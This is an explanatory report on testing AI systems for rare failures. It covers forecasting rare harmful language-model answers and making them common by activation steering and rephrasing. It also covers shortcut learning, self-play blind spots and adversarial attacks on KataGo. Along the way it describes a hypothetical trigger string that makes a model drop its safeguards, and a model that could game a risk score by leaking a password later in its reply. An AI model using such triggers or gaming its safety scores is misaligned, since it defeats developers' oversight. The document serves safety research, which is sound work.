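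The researchers tested their forecasting method on several versions of Anthropic's Claude models from 2024, using 19 hazardous subjects in chemistry and biology and up to 100,000 generated queries on each subject. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, the forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the truth in 86 percent of cases. Across all the test sizes they tried, some as small as 100 queries, 72 percent of forecasts were that close. The average error across all sizes was about fiftyfold, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The forecast was too low about a third of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores instead of just the top ten, was too low 72 percent of the time, presumably because ordinary queries don't predict extreme ones well.

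Even if it is off by a factor of ten, the forecast is more useful than a test with no failures. By the rule of three, 900 queries without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of 1 in 300, but a developer can use the forecast to judge whether to expect failures at 90,000 queries.

The forecast also matters when no single query is likely to produce a harmful answer. If a million queries each have a one in a million chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 63 percent.

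Jones and colleagues acknowledge several limits to these results. They never forecast for more than a thousand times as many queries as they tested, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would mean running billions of queries. Each forecast also relies on only ten scores, and a different test set can change the slope of the line. In most experiments, they computed the probability of one particular harmful sentence instead of measuring how often the model gave any harmful answer. This takes much less computation but misses every other way of saying the same thing.

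### Making failures common in order to count them

Directly measuring the real probability of a harmful answer requires sampling the model many times. If a model answers a query harmfully once in 10,000 tries, a tester needs 10,000 answers to expect a single failure, and has to repeat this for every query in the test.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled many answers from five small open models to see how much ordinary tests miss. They used 313 harmful requests from a standard collection, worded plainly and without tricks to get around the models' training. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, 1.6 percent of the requests produced a harmful answer. After 10,000 answers to each request, 74 percent had produced at least one. The share rose from 1.6 to 64 percent for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.3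 to 18 percent for Olmo-3-7B.

These figures are shares of requests, and many of the requests in the 74 percent drew a harmful answer only a few times in 10,000. Another model judged the answers, and even a very good judge makes mistakes on so many. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63 percent of requests would seem to have drawn a harmful one. Olmo's low figure suggests that the judge made fewer mistakes than that. If it erred equally often on every model's answers, its mistakes could explain at most about 18 points of Llama's 74 percent.

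To get such estimates with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues used *importance sampling*, an old method for studying rare events. The tester samples from an altered system in which failures are common, then gives each failure less weight to correct for the alteration. Suppose the original model produces a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and an altered copy produces it once in five. The tester counts each failure of the altered copy as 1/2,000 of a failure, because the original is 2,000 times less likely to produce that answer. In 500 samples, the altered copy fails about 100 times. The weighted count is 100/2,000, or 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 1 in 10,000, the original model's failure rate. If the tester had taken 500 samples from the original model instead, the chance of seeing no failures would have been 95 percent.

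In general, if p(x) is the original model's probability of giving answer x, q(x) is the altered model's, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k samples of the altered model is

(1/k) × the sum of h(x) p(x)/q(x)

The weighted estimate is correct on average as long as the altered model can produce every answer that the original can. But if the two models fail in very different ways, a few samples get enormous weights and the estimate becomes unstable. Angell and colleagues made their altered copies by *activation steering*. They recorded a model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, calculated the difference between the two averages, and added some of it to the model's activity as it wrote. To keep the copy close to the original, they could blend the two models' predictions at each word, or let the copy write only the opening and the original write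 the rest. The resulting estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

Because their method of measuring risk took little compute, they could also check how much the risk depends on wording. They had another model rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. Microsoft's Phi-4 had less than a one in a million chance of answering one request harmfully, but a 19 percent chance for the worst of its 25 rephrasings. An accurate estimate for one wording can therefore be useless when someone asks for the same thing in different words.

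Angell and colleagues then used extreme value theory, as Jones and colleagues had, to forecast the worst risk among queries outside the test. The forecasts were accurate, but this was a fairly easy trial. The researchers had split the rephrasings at random, so most of the "unseen" queries were new wordings of requests also in the test.

The method needs access to a model's internal workings, which outside testers of commercial models usually lack. It also works by causing failures on purpose. That is harmless when the failure is text that nobody acts on, but it could be dangerous with an agent that can send money or run code.

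### When the forecast is too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues on prompts from real users. For 85,601 prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of chatbot conversations, they measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. They tested eleven open models from Alibaba and Google, the largest about a hundred times the size of the smallest. Forecasts based on 44 prompts were too low for all eleven models at some of the deployment sizes they tried. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, the true worst case was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

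Such an error can occur when the test lacks a rare kind of input. If a dangerous kind makes up one query in 10,000, a test of 1,000 queries has a 90 percent chance of containing none, while a deployment of a million will contain about 100. If the test contains none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries. Even if those scores lie on a straight line, the forecast will be far too low, because the line describes only ordinary queries.

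Schwarzer and Niekum prove that this can happen, but they do not show that it caused the errors on the toxic prompts. Their mathematics allows for other causes, such as a tail that curves upwards beyond the range of the test. The small size of the test probably contributed too. On a similar measure for one of the smallest models, forecasts from 1,000 prompts were too low on average, while those from 5,000 were slightly too high and those from 25,000 were clearly too high. The result is therefore good evidence against relying on forecasts from very small tests, but weaker evidence that the method always underestimates the danger.

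If ordinary inputs contain no information about the rare ones, a better way of drawing the line will not help. Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead. At each step of training, they randomly split a large set of inputs into a small mock test and a large mock deployment. They fit the line to the mock test, measure how far it misses the highest scores in the mock deployment, and adjust the model to reduce that error. However, a model could also become easier to forecast by becoming uniformly dangerous. In one trial run without a safeguard, the forecast improved greatly, but the highest probability of the failure under study rose from about 11 percent to over 50 percent. Their main method therefore blocks any adjustment that would directly raise a risk score.

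They tested this method on a game in which a model must keep a password secret while users try to extract it. They designed it so that the most effective attacks, about 0.3 percent of the prompts, would usually be missing from the mock test. A typical forecast of the worst case was wrong by a factor of more than 50 before training and about two afterward. Training a model only to leak less made it about as safe as the new method did, but forecasts of its worst case were much less accurate. In a second experiment, an agent had to cross a grid while avoiding traps. The new method improved the raw forecast there about as much as ordinary training for a better score did.

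In the first attempts on real toxic prompts, the forecasts became much more accurate, but the models stopped giving usable answers, and most replies consisted of asterisks. Schwarzer and Niekum do not count those runs as a success. A version that changed the model as little as possible left normal replies intact and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 held-out sets of prompts. It cut the squared error by a factor of about three, a much smaller reduction than in the password game.

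A model could also learn to lower its score without becoming safer. The score in the password game depends only on the first word of a reply, so a model could learn to leak the password in the second sentence. To check, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from a model before and after training. The model leaked the password in 388 of them before training and in none after. This is reassuring for the password game, but the largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and they tested only on the kinds of input they had trained on.

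### Inputs that nobody has invented yet

All these methods use a set of inputs, such as miles of road or a file of user prompts, and their results apply to further inputs from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sources of inputs can be nearly identical by standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount in the worst case. If two inputs in every billion are of a new and dangerous kind, they barely change these measures, but a system that handles billions of inputs will encounter them.

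An opponent can make the change much larger. A model might drop its safeguards when it reads a string of text that would turn up by chance only once in 10¹⁵ ordinary queries. A test drawn from ordinary traffic will almost certainly not contain the string, and someone forecasting failures over the next billion queries could reasonably ignore it. But if somebody works out the string and posts it online, and one query in 10,000 then includes it, a service that answers a billion queries a day will fail 100,000 times a day. The rule of three has the same limitation. Even after 30,000 clean lifts, the port knows nothing about the risk from the saboteur's tape if he thinks of using it only later.

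Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who do not adapt to the model, and they name adaptation as an open problem. Instead of sampling, testers can search for inputs that an adaptive attacker might find, but Jones and colleagues warn that testers can search in the wrong place and miss a failure, or find one so obscure that it would never come up. They also suggest applying their forecast to live traffic, so that a developer can see the highest risk scores rising and intervene before a failure. This could catch an attacker who gets closer by trial and error on the live system, but not one who perfects the input on a private copy of the model, because the developer would not see those attempts.

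## Laboratory tests under unfamiliar conditions

A crane program can handle a lift badly even when nobody has taped the container. Ordinary training leaves weak points, which researchers have exposed by changing only the background of a photograph or the starting position of a game.

### Rare groups and average loss

During training, a developer scores each of a program's answers with a number that is larger the more wrong the answer is. This number is also called a loss, and training adjusts the program to make its average small. If the examples fall into groups, such as lifts in daylight, at night and in fog, the average is

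average loss = the sum over all groups g of (n_g / n) × (average loss in group g)

where n_g is the number of examples in group g and n is the total. If fog makes up 1 percent of the examples, it gets 1 percent of the weight, even if mistakes in fog are the ones that kill people.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, measured the effect with pictures of birds. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that 95 percent of waterbirds appeared over water and 95 percent of landbirds over land. Of the 4,795 training pictures, only 56 showed a waterbird on land. They then trained a standard image network to tell the two kinds of bird apart. On new pictures in the same proportions, it was right 97.3 percent of the time, but on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, it was right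 only 60 percent of the time, not much better than guessing. If a group makes up 1.2 percent of the pictures, getting 40 percent of it wrong lowers the average by only half a point.

A network that recognised blond hair in photographs of celebrities did even worse. Its accuracy was 94.8 percent on average but 41.1 percent for the group it classified least accurately. The rarest group was blond men, with 1,387 of about 163,000 training pictures.

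The bird network classified every training picture correctly, including the 56 rare ones, so the small weight of rare groups does not fully explain these results. Once every loss is close to zero, the weights hardly matter. The network had fitted the rare pictures without learning anything from them that worked on new ones. When Sagawa and colleagues added a strong penalty that kept the network from fitting every training picture, the weights mattered more, and the errors fell mostly on the rare cases. Average accuracy on new pictures was still 95.7 percent, but accuracy in the worst group fell to 21.3 percent.

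Sagawa and colleagues also trained the network to minimise the loss of whichever group was doing worst. This is a mild version of the game in which an adversary picks the conditions, since the adversary can choose any mixture of the known groups but cannot invent a new one. With the same penalty, worst-group accuracy rose from 21.3 to 84.6 percent for the birds, and average accuracy rose slightly. For hair colour, worst-group accuracy rose from 37.8 to 86.7 percent, while average accuracy fell by about two percentage points.

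So a developer can often fix the problem with little effort, but only after working out which groups to protect. A developer who had never thought about backgrounds, for example, would have had no reason to label them. The labels don't have to be exact, though. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced the label for sex with one for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant labels, worst-group accuracy for hair colour was still 78.9 percent.

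### Shortcuts

The bird network did badly on unusual backgrounds because it had partly learned to recognise water. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call a rule like this a *shortcut*, meaning that it works on the usual data but fails when conditions change. They trained a small network on pictures of stars and moons in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures of the same kind. When the stars and moons appeared in other places, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to tell them apart by position rather than shape.

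At least three rules fit the training pictures perfectly: one based on shape, one on position, and one on the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three would also classify every picture correctly in any test drawn from the same source, so even a million such pictures would not have shown which rule the network had learned. A few pictures with the objects moved would have been enough to find out.

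*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) shows how much a shortcut can inflate a score. The researchers collected about 158,000 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34 percent of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York and 1.2 percent of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The researchers trained a network on X-rays from both and measured the chance that it would rate a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without, so guessing would score 0.5. The network scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana, which was not in its training data.

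Much of the network's 0.931 evidently came from telling the two home hospital systems apart, so its lower score elsewhere doesn't necessarily mean it got worse when it moved. Within each home system, it scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. A network trained to identify the hospital system was correct for more than 99.9 percent of their X-rays, and ranking the X-rays by hospital system alone, with no information about the lungs, scored 0.861.

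To check this explanation, Zech and colleagues built new training sets that kept the overall share of pneumonia at 5 percent but varied how the cases were divided between the two hospital systems. When both systems had equal shares, the network did about as well on X-rays from Indiana as on X-rays from the systems it was trained on. When one had roughly ten times as much pneumonia as the other, the network's score rose on X-rays from those two systems but not on those from Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia, but the experiment is good evidence that the network used the hospital as a clue.

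Animals and people take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, until the researchers realised that the rats were smelling the paint. Students who memorise a chapter can do well in a multiple-choice exam without understanding the material. People also recognise a cow faster in a field than on a beach, but an unusual background affects them much less than it affects a network.

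### Equal scores, different behaviour

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found that the training data alone often doesn't determine which shortcut a network learns, so networks trained on the same data can have different flaws. They call a training process *underspecified* when it can produce many different programs that do equally well on the ordinary test.

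They illustrate the idea with a standard model of epidemics. Early on, when almost everybody is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows at the rate

β − 1/D

where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is how many days an infection lasts. Early case counts reveal only this difference. Growth of 10 percent a day fits β = 0.3 with infections of 5 days, but it also fits β = 0.15 with infections of 20 days. In the first case, about 6 percent of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second about 30 percent. A forecaster who checks the model only against early data cannot tell which is coming.

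D'Amour and colleagues then trained 50 image networks that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. On the standard test, their accuracy averaged 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the average was 19.7 percent and the standard deviation 2.4 points. A network's score on the standard test did not predict its score on the pixelated pictures, so choosing the best of the 50 by the standard test would not have helped a developer find one that handled pixelated pictures well. The networks' accuracy varied much less under some other changes, such as altered brightness.

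Ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease showed the same pattern. They again differed only in random choices, and their accuracy was similar on the ordinary test. Their accuracy varied more on pictures from a type of camera that had not been used for the training pictures.

Fifty ports that each trained their own crane program would therefore be less likely to fail together than fifty ports with copies of one. Developers can also use the variation by training several versions, testing them all under the unusual condition, and releasing the best. As with the birds, this requires someone to think of the condition first. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that requiring good performance under such a condition need not reduce accuracy on ordinary cases.

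D'Amour and colleagues repeated the test with 30 copies of a larger network that had learned from far more pictures. Its accuracy on pixelated pictures was 55.5 percent, almost three times that of the smaller network, and its copies differed less from one another than the smaller network's copies did. On pictures with altered contrast, however, they differed more.

### Positions that self-play does not reach

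A program that learns a game by playing against itself produces its own training data. AlphaZero, a program by the AI company DeepMind, learned this way and became better than any human at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. But such a program learns mostly about positions that arise when it plays itself and may have little experience of others.

For most games, nobody knows the perfect move, so it is hard to measure how far a superhuman player falls short. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, avoided this problem by training agents with AlphaZero's method on two games small enough for a computer to solve exactly. They then compared each of the agents' moves with the solver's.

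In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four. Over 60 games, the agents chose a best move 78.5 percent of the time, and every game contained at least one mistake. On average, the first mistake came within the first two moves. Starting from 56 random positions, the agents found a best move in only 33.

The other game, Chomp, starts with a rectangle of squares. Players take turns removing a square along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever takes the poisoned top-left corner loses. When a winning move existed, the agents chose one on 60.9 percent of turns on a 9 by 10 board and 47.4 percent on a 10 by 11 board. Their first move was wrong in every one of these games. The method itself was working, since on square boards the agents matched the solver on every winning turn of the sample games.

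The likely reason is that a self-taught player learns from a mistake only if its opponent exploits it. Here the opponent was the same network, which often failed to do so. The player to move won from 117 of the 814 Connect Four positions that the solver judged lost for that player. From those games, the network then learned to rate the positions as good. Kong and colleagues consider this explanation plausible but say that their experiments do not separate it from others, such as too little search before each move.

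Agents whose training included the solver's advice played all 60 games on the larger Chomp board perfectly. But from random positions on the same board, they still chose the wrong move in 6 of 35 cases. Perfect play may never lead to those positions, so an agent that plays perfectly gets little practice at them. An opponent's odd move can still lead to them.

This study is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the gap in a superhuman player, because it compares the agents with a solver rather than with people, and the games are small. The Connect Four solver also ranks a quick win above a slow one, so some of the "mistakes" may still have been winning moves. There are also examples from much stronger programs. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2016 match in which DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. In the game it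 lost, AlphaGo failed to predict Lee's 78th move and made an error soon afterwards. Other superhuman Go programs have since lost to opponents trained to beat them.

### A targeting program and a new sensor

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. Defense One reported his account in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, and Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) later repeated it, citing Defense One. The program had worked well on data from a sensor that looked for a single missile from an oblique angle. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

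Simpson was more worried that the program assigned 90 percent confidence to its answers. The 90 percent in the headline refers to this confidence, not a measured success rate. He blamed the training data but did not think the air force should give up on such programs.

The test is weaker evidence than its fame might suggest. The angle, the sensor and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the drop cannot be attributed to the angle alone. Defense One does not report the number of images or the accuracy under the original conditions, and "maybe about" suggests that Simpson was speaking from memory. Still, the bird and X-ray experiments would lead one to expect this kind of failure. It is also harder for an armed force to fix than for a car company, which can photograph pedestrians from every angle. Pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are scarce, and many come from the same kind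 of satellite or drone. Researchers increasingly fill the gap with artificial pictures.

Neither Simpson's test nor the laboratory experiments can reveal how often the difficult conditions occur in use. If a program's accuracy is a in familiar conditions and b in unfamiliar ones, and a share s of its cases are unfamiliar, its accuracy in use is

(1 − s)a + sb

The experimenters measure a and b but choose s. For the small image networks, a was 75.9 percent and b, on pixelated pictures, was 19.7 percent. If one picture in 1,000 is pixelated, accuracy in use falls by less than a tenth of a point. If half are, it falls to 47.8 percent. To find s, someone has to record the conditions in which the program actually works, and s can change quickly. If an air force replaces its oblique sensors with overhead ones, s goes from almost zero to one in a day.

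### Newer models and agents

The image networks in these experiments are tiny compared with today's models, which have learned from far more varied data. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 136 families of four closely related easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96 to 98 percent of single tries correctly, but their average chance of answering all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row, was 85.8 percent. Most of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures.

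People who answered one question from each family were right 90.8 percent of the time, less often than the best models on single tries. Kelly and colleagues have no human figure for 16 correct answers in a row. It would be about 21 percent if people's errors were independent, but the errors probably cluster, which would raise the figure. The study is therefore no evidence that the models are less reliable than people on these questions. The selection of questions also favoured people, because the researchers kept a question only if at least one of several earlier models had failed it and at least three of four people had solved it. Because of this selection, the results do not show how often models fail at simple tasks in ordinary use.

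Unusual versions of a familiar task caused much more trouble in a study of chess. Hu and colleagues asked six language models from 2025 to evaluate 500 positions without pawns, then rotated the board by 180 degrees and asked again. Without pawns, the rotation doesn't change who is winning. Even the most consistent model scored the original and rotated positions within three pawns' worth of each other in only 10.6 percent of pairs. The models often declared the rotated position illegal. An average over only the pairs with two ordinary scores would have hidden most of these failures, because the models often refused to give such a score. Newer models may do better, but these six were already large, and their answers still depended heavily on where pieces usually stand.

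AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, are much less likely to succeed on every try than on a single try. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 507 office tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or paying a refund, and had each model try every task 20 times. A program checked whether the right records had changed and no others. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5 percent of tries but succeeded all 20 times on only 47.5 percent of tasks. For the Chinese model Kimi-K3, the figures were 57.4 and 17.6 percent. Many failed tries ended normally after the agent had made valid changes, so a user might not have noticed anything wrong.

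The figure for Opus 5 is better than it may look, because its failures are concentrated on some tasks and it does nearly half of all the tasks dependably. If it had the same 66.5 percent chance of success on every task, it would succeed 20 times in a row on only about 0.03 percent of them. A company that knew which tasks it does dependably could hand those to the model and keep people on the rest, though 20 successes are far too few to rule out a rare failure.

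The most capable model is not always the most consistent. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of programming in unfamiliar code, gave each model five runs at every task. Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved 47 tasks at least once, compared with 36 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but Astra solved 15 tasks on all five runs and Opus 5.5 only 9. Claude Fable 5.1's results on individual tasks varied the most between runs, but its overall score was the steadiest because the ups and downs cancelled out. *OpenGameEval* (2026), which tests agents on programming computer games, reports that the success rate drops by about 31 percentage points when all five tries have to succeed instead of just one.

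To measure consistency separately from ability, Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and calculated

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeeded. The score is 1 if an agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Over two years of new models, this score improved little, and small models often did as well on it as large ones or better. The researchers suspect that a larger model knows more ways to attempt a task and so varies more between runs. Agents coped well when the researchers made a fifth of their tool calls fail, but many did noticeably worse when someone merely reworded the instructions.

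Other parts of reliability did improve. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence matched their results better, though there are exceptions. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a group of OpenAI coding agents that succeeded on 93 percent of runs but reported an average confidence of 32.1 percent. Such underconfidence is the opposite of the error in Simpson's test, and it is less dangerous because it leads people to check good work rather than trust bad work.

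Consistency scores count all failures equally, but *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are harmless while a few are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues therefore left safety out of their overall score, so that good results elsewhere could not hide a rare disaster. In their customer-service tests, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, and severe violations were rare. But the tests had only 26 tasks, which makes 130 conversations at five runs each. Even if none of those contained a severe violation, by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3 percent.

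## Experiments with an opponent who searches for failures

The researchers who pixelated photographs or moved stars and moons around had to think of each unusual condition before testing it. An opponent can instead search for a program's weak points automatically, by trying a huge number of situations and keeping the ones that make it fail.

*When Actions Disappear* (2026) compares random interference with interference by an opponent that searches for failures, using small poker games. A trained player's average result was −0.13 without interference. It fell to −0.89 when the experimenters removed some of the player's options at random, and to −1.89 when a second program chose which options to remove. The second program therefore lowered the result 2.3 times as much as random removal did. But no real poker opponent can remove another player's options. In the best-known experiments of this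 type, on the board game Go, the opponent could only make legal moves.

### How KataGo chooses a move

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a 19 by 19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board wins. KataGo is a free Go program released in 2019 that many professionals use to practise and analyse games. It learned by playing against itself, much as AlphaZero did. For any position, its neural network gives a probability for each next move and an estimate of the chance of winning.

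If KataGo plays the move its network rates highest without searching, it is about as strong as one of the hundred best players in Europe. Usually it searches first. It follows a promising line of moves to a position it has not yet examined, has the network evaluate that position, and uses the result to revise its ratings of the moves that led there. Each repetition is called a *visit*. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) estimates that KataGo is already superhuman at 128 visits per move and much stronger than the best human players at 4,096.

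Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to trick. It was trained through self-play, in which a program always faces an opponent that is trying to win, and mathematicians have proved that an idealised form of self-play leads to a strategy nobody can exploit.

### An opponent trained against a frozen copy

Wang and colleagues trained an attacker network from scratch by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. A Go program that searches ahead normally assumes that its opponent will play as it would, but the attacker used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

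An untrained attacker loses every game to a superhuman player, which gives it little to learn from. The researchers therefore started it against an early, weaker version of KataGo and switched to a stronger one whenever the attacker was winning often enough. Later they also gradually increased the number of visits KataGo used.

The first attacker won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with only 0.13 percent as much computing as KataGo. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the attacker won by getting KataGo to pass while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules in use. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing when passing could still affect the result. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

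They repeated the training against the patched version and got a second attacker, which won in a completely different way. This one needed about 14 percent as much computing as KataGo, or roughly six years of work for a single graphics processor. It also beat KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games played | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
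| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 10 million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour for each move on a powerful home computer.

The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, shows six of the attacker's wins against KataGo at 10 million visits, by about 90 to 168 points on a 361-point board. It also shows two games that the attacker lost, by about 128 and 283 points. The attacker gives up much of the board to set its trap, so it has little territory left when the trap fails.

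The attacker is otherwise a poor player. It played more than 2,300 games against people on a public Go server and ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. One of the researchers, a novice, also beat it. These games may slightly understate its strength, because it was still predicting its opponents' moves as if they were KataGo. Even so, novices beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. KataGo's record against strong players therefore did not show how badly it could play in the worst case.

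### The ring that KataGo misjudges

In Go, neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group. A player captures an opponent's group by occupying every empty point next to it, then takes the group off the board. Both players therefore have to track which groups are running out of empty points.

The attacker first places a few stones where they look doomed. KataGo surrounds them with stones that eventually form a closed ring. The attacker then slowly builds a wall around the ring. This traps the ring between the wall and the stones inside it, and KataGo has to break out or capture some of the attacker's stones to save it.

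A Go expert on the team went through a typical game move by move. The attacker began its wall at move 74, and until move 189 KataGo could still have saved the ring with a simple move. The expert thought that even someone who had played for only a few months might have found it. KataGo played elsewhere and lost the ring and the game. Like the air force's target-recognition program, KataGo can be very confident when it is badly wrong. In most such games, it rates its chance of winning above 99 percent until shortly before the capture, and often until one move before.

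David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that programs of this kind have trouble evaluating groups that loop around and connect to themselves. Such groups are very rare in normal games. Wang and colleagues tested this idea with pairs of nearly identical positions, one with a complete ring and the other with a broken one. In one pair, the only difference was the colour of a single stone. The change did not affect which groups were safe or the best next move, but it dramatically changed the evaluations of many versions of KataGo. This is good evidence that the ring itself causes the network's errors. It also fits Kong and colleagues' explanation of the Connect Four mistakes, that self-play leaves errors uncorrected when neither side exploits them.

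More search corrected some of KataGo's mistakes, but not all of them. The researchers took ten positions in which KataGo had missed its last chance to save the game at 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. These positions came from games against an earlier version of the attacker. The final version had trained against deeper search, and it set traps that took more moves to close. The researchers picked five positions from its wins against KataGo at 1 million visits. Even with 1 billion visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

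### People and other programs

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and learned to set the trap without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that someone outside the team ran on a public server, where it was the strongest program available. Pelrine even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the same trick against KataGo and four other leading programs, ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai.

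The attacker itself did much worse against programs it had not trained on, winning 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Still, even the best human players almost never beat either program. Different teams built these programs using similar training methods, and the programs ended up with the same weakness. Replacing KataGo with Leela Zero would therefore offer little protection against a person who knows the trick.

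Enthusiasts and professionals had been playing against KataGo for about three years before these experiments, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited either flaw. Those games tested KataGo in positions that people normally reach, so they were very weak evidence about positions that somebody might create on purpose.

### Training on known attacks

KataGo's developers responded with *adversarial training*, training a system on attacks so that it learns to withstand them. Wu picked positions with rings from the attacker's games, and from December 2022 about 0.08 percent of KataGo's practice games started from such positions. By May 2023, the original attacker could not win any of 50 games against the newest KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits.

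That result concerns a fixed attack. An *adaptive attack* is developed against a particular defence after it is in place. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried adaptive attacks on three defences, the first of them KataGo's own. They took the old attacker, whose win rate had dropped to zero, and trained it further against the defended program. Its win rate rose to 92 percent, and the extra training took only 8 percent as much computing as the defence. It still won by capturing rings, but built them slightly differently.

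KataGo's developers then added positions from the new attacks to the training data. Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker, which won 56 percent of its games against the May 2024 version of KataGo, the newest in these experiments, when KataGo used 65,536 visits.

Another of their attackers found a flaw unrelated to rings. It set up positions in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then needed to capture one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbade the recapture. Giving up the stones would not have helped KataGo even without that rule. This attacker won 91 percent of games against KataGo at 512 visits, though it did much worse when KataGo searched more deeply. KataGo had trained with the rule, and its network receives a signal marking the moves it forbids.

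### Nine rounds of attack and defence

If each defence covers only known attacks, the natural remedy is to keep finding new ones. For their second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo until it reliably beat the latest attacker, then trained the attacker until it was winning again or had used up its computing budget. During the defensive stages, KataGo played 18 percent of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its skill at normal play.

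The final program beat the attackers from all earlier rounds, typically losing only a few percent of games. But after the researchers trained the attacker once more, it won 90 percent of games, having used 26 percent as much computing as the program. When the program searched with 65,536 visits, the attacker still won 42 percent of games. A separate attacker, which had never played against the intermediate versions, won 81 percent of games at 512 visits after using less than 5 percent as much computing as the program.

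The attacks from the nine rounds look nearly the same to a human player. They differ in the size and position of the ring and in the arrangement of stones inside it, but all are about equally easy to stop, and a player who understands one attack understands the rest. KataGo seems to have learned to handle each variation without learning the general idea.

### A different kind of network

The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which analyses the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule might fail on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly.

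The new program reached the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits per move, and it won two of three games against professionals. But the attacker, after further training, beat it in 78 percent of games at 65,536 visits. The original attacker, without retraining, won 2.5 percent of games against it at 512 visits. Convolution is evidently not the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that only plays its equal may never reach the positions that would expose its mistakes. They did not test this by training a program another way.

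### What the defences did achieve

All three defences increased the computing needed for an attack. Stopping a fixed attack took little computing, and in the nine-round experiment the search for new attacks took 18 times as much as the defence. Tseng and colleagues think a Go program might become fully secure if it trained on a large enough collection of attacks, provided that someone finds a way to generate them with less computing.

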